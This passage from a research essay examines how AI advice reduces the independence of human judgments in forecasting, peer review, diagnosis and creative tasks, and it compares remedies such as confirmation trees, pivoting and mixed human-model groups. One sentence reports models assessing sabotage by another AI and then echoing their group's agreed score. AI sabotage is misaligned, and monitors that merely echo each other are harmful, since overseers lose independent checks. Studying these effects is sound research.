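The correlation between the models' pattern and the crowd's was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 afterwards, whereas AI influence should have raised it. Spiro infers that the models had learned biases that people already held. In the wheat model, an AI that shared people's existing biases did the most damage.

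The inference is plausible, but five topics are too few to support it. Without the technology topic, which had only 16 questions before the launch, the correlation drops from 0.87 to 0.55. The change from 0.87 to −0.28 could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). The comparison may also be uneven, because the models have one set of averages for both periods. If those averages pool all the questions, about three-quarters of the questions come from before the launch. An unusual run of outcomes in those years would then push the models' averages and the crowd's early averages in the same direction, even if neither had learned from the other.

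### What before-and-after records can show

A before-and-after comparison can reveal a large, sudden change in a crowd's judgment, but a gradual one is hard to separate from changes in the news, the questions and the forecasters. Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find early dependence on AI. Its crowd was about twice as accurate as the models Spiro tested, so experienced users had good reason to ignore the models. Less skilled people may have relied on chatbots sooner and more heavily.

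The records also don't show who used AI. If a tenth of forecasters copy a chatbot and the rest ignore it, the crowd's forecasts as a whole barely change, even though the errors of that tenth become highly correlated. Identifying those forecasters would require individual forecasts and some record of each person's AI use.

Newer forecasting records include AI agents as well as people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026. If forecasts on the site become more alike, the cause may be similarity among the agents rather than a change in how people think.

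A brief outage of a popular chatbot would make a cleaner test than its launch, because an outage takes AI away from many people for a few hours while the news and the questions stay much the same. Researchers could check whether the spread of new forecasts on each question widens during the outage and narrows again afterwards.

The ICLR 2026 peer reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues studied offer another kind of record, since they must cover some papers with two AI-generated reviews and some with two written by people. If the two AI-generated scores were consistently closer together than the two human ones, the AI-generated reviews would count as less than two separate opinions. Editors could check this without knowing a paper's true quality, although they would need to allow for AI reviewers' generally higher scores.

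### How good the AI forecasters are now

If the Metaculus crowd had adopted the average of Spiro's three models outright, its Brier score would have worsened from 0.084 to about 0.15. The best AI forecasters have since improved a great deal.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots in the 2026 contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker bots made the AI side much worse.

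The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using the institute's own test on future events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that test date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The Metaculus contest is better evidence because people and bots competed in the same season.

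Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 forecasters' records and found that none had clearly beaten that price. A model can score well on these questions by repeating what human traders think, but its forecasts are then not independent of theirs and repeat their errors.

Most people consult general chatbots rather than specialised forecasting systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. Access to current information makes a large difference. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models forecast from memory alone, and the simple average of their forecasts for events after their training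 data ended scored 0.313, which is worse than always answering "50 per cent". A person who asks a chatbot about a recent event without letting it search may get much worse advice than the contest results suggest.

Douven also used earlier questions to train a simple formula for weighting the 15 models. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' than to models that were individually accurate, and it lowered the score to 0.241. Someone who knew the models' track records could therefore exploit the differences in their errors, but ordinary users who each pick one chatbot don't combine models this way.

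A crowd that adopts an AI's answers loses whatever its members knew that the AI did not, even if the AI is as accurate as the crowd. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives some evidence that this knowledge has value. Its AI system was less accurate than prediction markets, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the markets alone, so their errors must have been partly independent. If most traders asked a similar AI before they bet, the market price would already contain the AI's errors, and combining the two would correct fewer of them.

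## Tests of ways to keep users' judgments independent

Combining an AI's forecast with a market price helps only while the traders know things that the AI doesn't. Anyone who relies on many people's judgments can try to protect that knowledge at four points: before people see the AI's advice, in the advice itself, when combining the answers, and when choosing who takes part.

### Answering before the advice arrives

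An answer that someone records before consulting an AI is one that the AI can't have influenced. The hybrid confirmation tree is a decision procedure that relies on such answers:

1. One person and the AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without the AI's help, and that answer is final.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders will be rearrested. The researchers simulated the tree rather than having people follow it. They took the AI's recorded answers, paired people who had judged the same case unaided,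 and counted how often the tree would have given the right answer.

The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The difference comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Share of all cases | Right after the person sees the AI's advice | Right after a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
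| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and so sided with a correct AI twice as often. This raised accuracy across all cases by about 8 points (37 per cent of 21), but the second person also did worse when the AI was wrong, which lowered it by about 4 (33 per cent of 13). The tree is therefore better only if the AI is right in most disagreements. On cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement.

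In 16 further comparisons, the AI also explained its answers or highlighted evidence for them. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time on that task, so a second person's answer was little better than chance.

The main drawback is that the tree needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because the usual arrangement never had a second person. In an earlier paper by the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The tree was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. Their calculations show that, if all the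 judgments are independent, the tree beats the three-person vote whenever the AI is more accurate than the average person. It is most likely to beat the AI alone as well when the AI and the people are about equally accurate and their decisions are not too closely correlated.

The tree keeps the people's judgments independent, but its final decisions are not independent of one another if everyone uses the same AI. Suppose that people are right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and all their errors are independent. When the AI is right, the tree fails only if both people are wrong, so it is right 91 per cent of the time. When the AI is wrong, the tree is right only if both people are, which happens 49 per cent of the time. Overall, the tree is right 82.6 per cent of the time, more often than the AI alone (80 per cent) or a majority vote of three people (78.4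 per cent).

Suppose that 101 hospitals each follow the procedure on the same yes-or-no question. When the AI is wrong, slightly more than half the hospitals will tend to be wrong too. The majority of hospitals is right about 88 per cent of the time, whereas a majority of the 101 people who judged first would almost always be right. By the covariance formula for a shared AI, two hospitals' errors have a correlation of about 0.2. If each hospital instead had one person who saw the advice and responded to it at the rates in the table, the correlation would be 0.05 and the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The procedure suits a hospital deciding about its own patient, but someone polling all 101 hospitals would get a more accurate majority by counting the first answers.

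The order in which people and the AI work matters for ideas as well as decisions. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and its explanation, and some had to invent a metaphor before the AI helped explain it. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group.

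| Average similarity (higher means less variety) | No AI | AI suggests the metaphor | Person invents it, AI helps explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied them, but found no reliable change when people using the AI invented their own. When they compared the metaphors together with their explanations, however, the texts from people who used the AI but invented their own metaphors were also more alike than the unaided ones. The AI had made the wording more uniform but left people's ideas about as varied as before.

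### Giving people different advice

Recording first answers takes effort, and many users go to a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet. Designers could instead vary what the chatbot tells different users. Personalized advice helped in the image experiments of Fügener and colleagues, and separate AI predictions for each user helped in simulations by Lu and colleagues. Designers could also have one model play different characters, or personas, which takes fewer resources.

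Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested whether giving an AI model different personas makes its story ideas less alike. They used the story-writing task from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which every idea came from the same prompt. When they ran that prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 0.91. They then created ten personas, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and generated 30 plots with each. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 0.83.

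In the second stage, people wrote eight-sentence stories with no AI ideas, one idea or up to five. The program drew the ideas at random from the 300 plots. The 97 stories analyzed were about equally similar in all three groups, scoring 0.906 with no ideas, 0.901 with one and 0.902 with up to five. Doshi and Hauser had found that AI ideas raised similarity by 0.009 with one idea and 0.007 with up to five.

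These results suggest that varied ideas can prevent the loss of variety. Wan and Kalman also report that receiving one AI idea made stories more varied than unaided ones, but this is less certain because the effect was statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.019) and not in a more conservative one (p = 0.10). The study was small, and none of its participants received ideas from the uniform prompt, so the comparison with uniform advice relies on different people in an earlier experiment.

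Stories can't be right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether personas make people's errors more independent. On questions of fact, personas might change only how varied the answers look. If a model overestimates the wheat harvest, Carlos and the other nine personas may give ten different figures centred on the same overestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw something similar when they raised the temperature of their models. To find out whether personas do better, researchers would have to give users the personas' advice on questions with known answers and measure the correlation of the users' errors.

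Personas also produce less variety than the people they imitate. Dong and Yakura built a persona for each of their participants, using details such as age, education and first language, and had three models write metaphors in those roles. Every simulated group's metaphors were less varied than those of every human group, including the people who had used the AI's ideas. The best model's metaphors were about 75 per cent as varied as those of the unaided writers. Raising the temperature increased variety up to a point, but the one setting that went further produced text in which about one word in seven was gibberish.

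Users can also consult several AIs at once. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers. Participants predicted from short profiles whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. Each of the 260 people in this part of the study made 50 predictions, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions.

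People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7 per cent with three and 70.6 per cent with one. Five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task. When the five split three to two, people were no more accurate after reading the advice than before.

Agreement among the advisers strongly influenced people, even when the advisers were wrong. The table shows how often people with three advisers kept a correct answer after most or all of the advisers contradicted it.

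| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser helped many people keep a correct answer, but it also made people who had started out wrong less likely to accept a correct majority. On the income task, they switched to the right answer 90 per cent of the time when all three advisers gave it, and 46 per cent when only two did.

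Unanimous advice deserves some extra trust if the advisers are reasonably independent. Tsuchiya and Baba chose models because their predictions varied, and drew a separate panel at random for each participant. A person who asks three popular chatbots gets advisers that often share mistakes, and many other people ask the same three. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't measure the correlation between participants' errors, but the wheat model shows what might happen.

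Suppose that all 100 estimators see the average of three AIs, each with a squared error of 25, and that the AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.6, close to what Fortuna and Bertalanič found for different models. Their average has a squared error of 18.3. If people still move halfway towards the advice, the crowd's squared error is 4.8, down from 6.5 with one AI. But if the AIs' agreement persuades people to move 70 per cent of the way, the crowd's squared error rises to 9.1, even though each person's falls to 18, from 31 with one AI. A panel of AIs could therefore make each user more accurate but users' errors more alike, because its advice is both more accurate and more persuasive.

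### Correcting the average afterwards

People who follow good advice from an AI give it some weight in their own answers, and averaging those answers can then give the AI far too much weight. Someone who has people's answers from both before and after the advice can correct for this.

Suppose four people estimate a harvest and their average is 100. They all consult an AI that says 120, and each moves halfway towards it, so their new average is 110. The AI now accounts for half of that average. If it is only as accurate as one of the people, and all five errors are independent, it should count as one opinion out of five. The best estimate is then 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 104. The analyst can get there without asking anybody anything further:

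corrected estimate = first average + (deserved weight / actual weight) × (second average − first average)

In this example, the formula gives 100 + (0.2 / 0.5) × 10 = 104, which moves the second average back towards the first. If the AI is instead as accurate as the average of 12 people, it should get 12 parts out of 16, or a weight of 0.75. The formula then gives 100 + (0.75 / 0.5) × 10 = 115, which is further from the first average than the second one was, because people had trusted the AI too little.

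*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, develops this kind of correction, known as pivoting, from a Bayesian model of what the AI and each forecaster know. In three laboratory experiments, the pivoted forecast was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the average of people's unaided forecasts and the plain average of AI-assisted forecasts, and in many cases it was more accurate than all three.

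Even matching the best of the three alternatives is useful, since nobody may know beforehand which one it will be. But the four-person example assumes that the analyst knows how accurate the AI is compared with the people, and a correction based on a wrong guess would move the average too far or not far enough. The correction also works for numbers and probabilities but not directly for votes. And it fixes only the combined estimate, so the four people's individual answers still share the AI's error.

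*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) explains that information people share can bias the average of even a large and skilled crowd. It credits Palley and Soll (2019) with the original pivoting method, which needs answers from only one point in time. As the paper describes it, each person gives an estimate and also guesses the average of everyone else's. People expect others to know what is common knowledge but can't expect them to know what they themselves know privately, so their guesses about others rely more on the shared information. An analyst can use the gap between the two averages to reduce the weight of that information.

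This method might make a survey usable even if everyone had consulted a chatbot before being asked for a first answer. It would depend on people realizing that the others had asked a chatbot too. Someone who thought only they had the chatbot's answer would not expect it to affect other people's estimates, and the gap would then misrepresent how much the crowd had in common.

### Mixing people and models

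The remaining option is to choose a group whose members make different mistakes. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, compared how well groups of people, groups of AI models and mixed groups could tell real news headlines from altered ones. The altered headlines replaced one group of people with another, for example by saying that women rather than men felt better off.

The Q-statistic measures how far two members of a group made the same mistakes. It is 0 if their errors are independent and approaches 1 as the errors coincide. It averaged 0.39 between people, 0.86 between models and 0.55 within mixed groups. Some of this overlap comes from hard headlines, which people and models both tend to misjudge, but everyone faced the same task, so the gap between people and models is still informative.

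The average person was right 55 per cent of the time and the average model 61 per cent. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight.

| Members | Simple average | Weights learned from other headlines |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Best models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and best models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

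With a simple average, mixing people with random models was slightly worse than using the models alone, because the people were less accurate. The people's variety helped when the weights reflected how well each member did on each kind of headline. With such weights, a group of people even beat a group of random models that were individually more accurate. But learning the weights requires questions with known answers and a record of how each member did on them.

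Medical diagnoses show the same advantage. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that used more than 2,100 case descriptions, five AI models and over 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of models outperformed 85 per cent of the human diagnosticians, but when the models failed, people often knew the answer. Adding one model to a group of people, or people to a group of models, improved the results, and groups with several people and several models were the most accurate. The researchers formed these groups by computer and tested them on written cases, not real patients.

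In both studies, people answered without consulting the models whose answers were later combined with theirs. If doctors ask a chatbot before they give their diagnoses, a group of four doctors and one chatbot may contain far fewer than five separate opinions. The benefit of mixed groups therefore depends on people answering unaided, and somebody has to make sure they do.

Models can also discuss a question among themselves before anyone uses their answer. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room and asked them to agree on an answer within ten rounds. In one task, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph. The agreed estimates had 16 per cent less squared error than the average of the three models' first estimates. When all three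 were copies of the same model, discussion brought no reliable improvement, whichever model was used. The same was true when the models reviewed machine-learning papers.

This fits Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that copies of a model grow more alike when they read one another's answers but keep the error they share. But mixed groups weren't always best. Google's model, working alone, beat them at counting disks and forecasting World Cup football, and Anthropic's beat them at reviewing papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that a mixed group is still the safer choice, because nobody could have known in advance which model would be best at which task.

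After models discuss a question, their answers are less independent of each other. When the task was to detect sabotage by another AI, the models privately repeated the score their group had agreed on in 417 of 447 cases. Counting those repeated scores as separate votes would add nothing. If a company ran such a discussion behind its chatbot and gave the result to every user, the users would have a more accurate adviser but would still all share it.

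### Who has to do the work

The remedies place their demands on different people.

| Remedy | Users | Interface designers | Whoever combines the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Judge cases without the AI's help | Hide the AI's answer from both people | Pays for a second judgment in up to half of cases |
| AI personas | No extra work | Vary the instructions between users | Still has to check for shared errors |
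| Several AI advisers | Read and compare more advice | Make dissent visible without overloading people | Allows for errors the AIs have in common |
| Pivoting | Answer before and after the advice | Store both answers | Estimates how much weight the AI deserves |
| Mixed groups | Some answer without AI | Keep people and models apart until all have answered | Learns who is reliable on which questions |

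Personas require the least effort from users, but there is also the least evidence that they make errors more independent. The hybrid confirmation tree, pivoting and mixed groups all require people to work something out for themselves first, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

In Dong and Yakura's study, an independent panel of 351 people rated metaphors as more creative when the AI had supplied the ideas, but those metaphors made the whole collection less varied. A writer who wants a high rating therefore has a reason to use the AI's idea, even though the collection would be more varied if most writers didn't. The exception was non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language, for whom higher ratings and greater variety went together.

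The wheat model has the same conflict, because the best weight on the AI's answer is far higher for an individual than for the crowd. But individuals and the crowd can use different estimates. Each person can record a first estimate, then revise it using the AI's advice and plan around the revised one. Anyone who needs the crowd's view can average the first estimates with the AI's answer, counting that answer as a few extra people.

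Recording people's answers before they consult a chatbot doesn't help where the final answer is the vote, as in an election, or where they have already consulted one before anyone asks for their opinion. People also need a reason to take care over an answer they are about to revise. A forecasting contest would give them one if it awarded points for the first forecast as well as the last.
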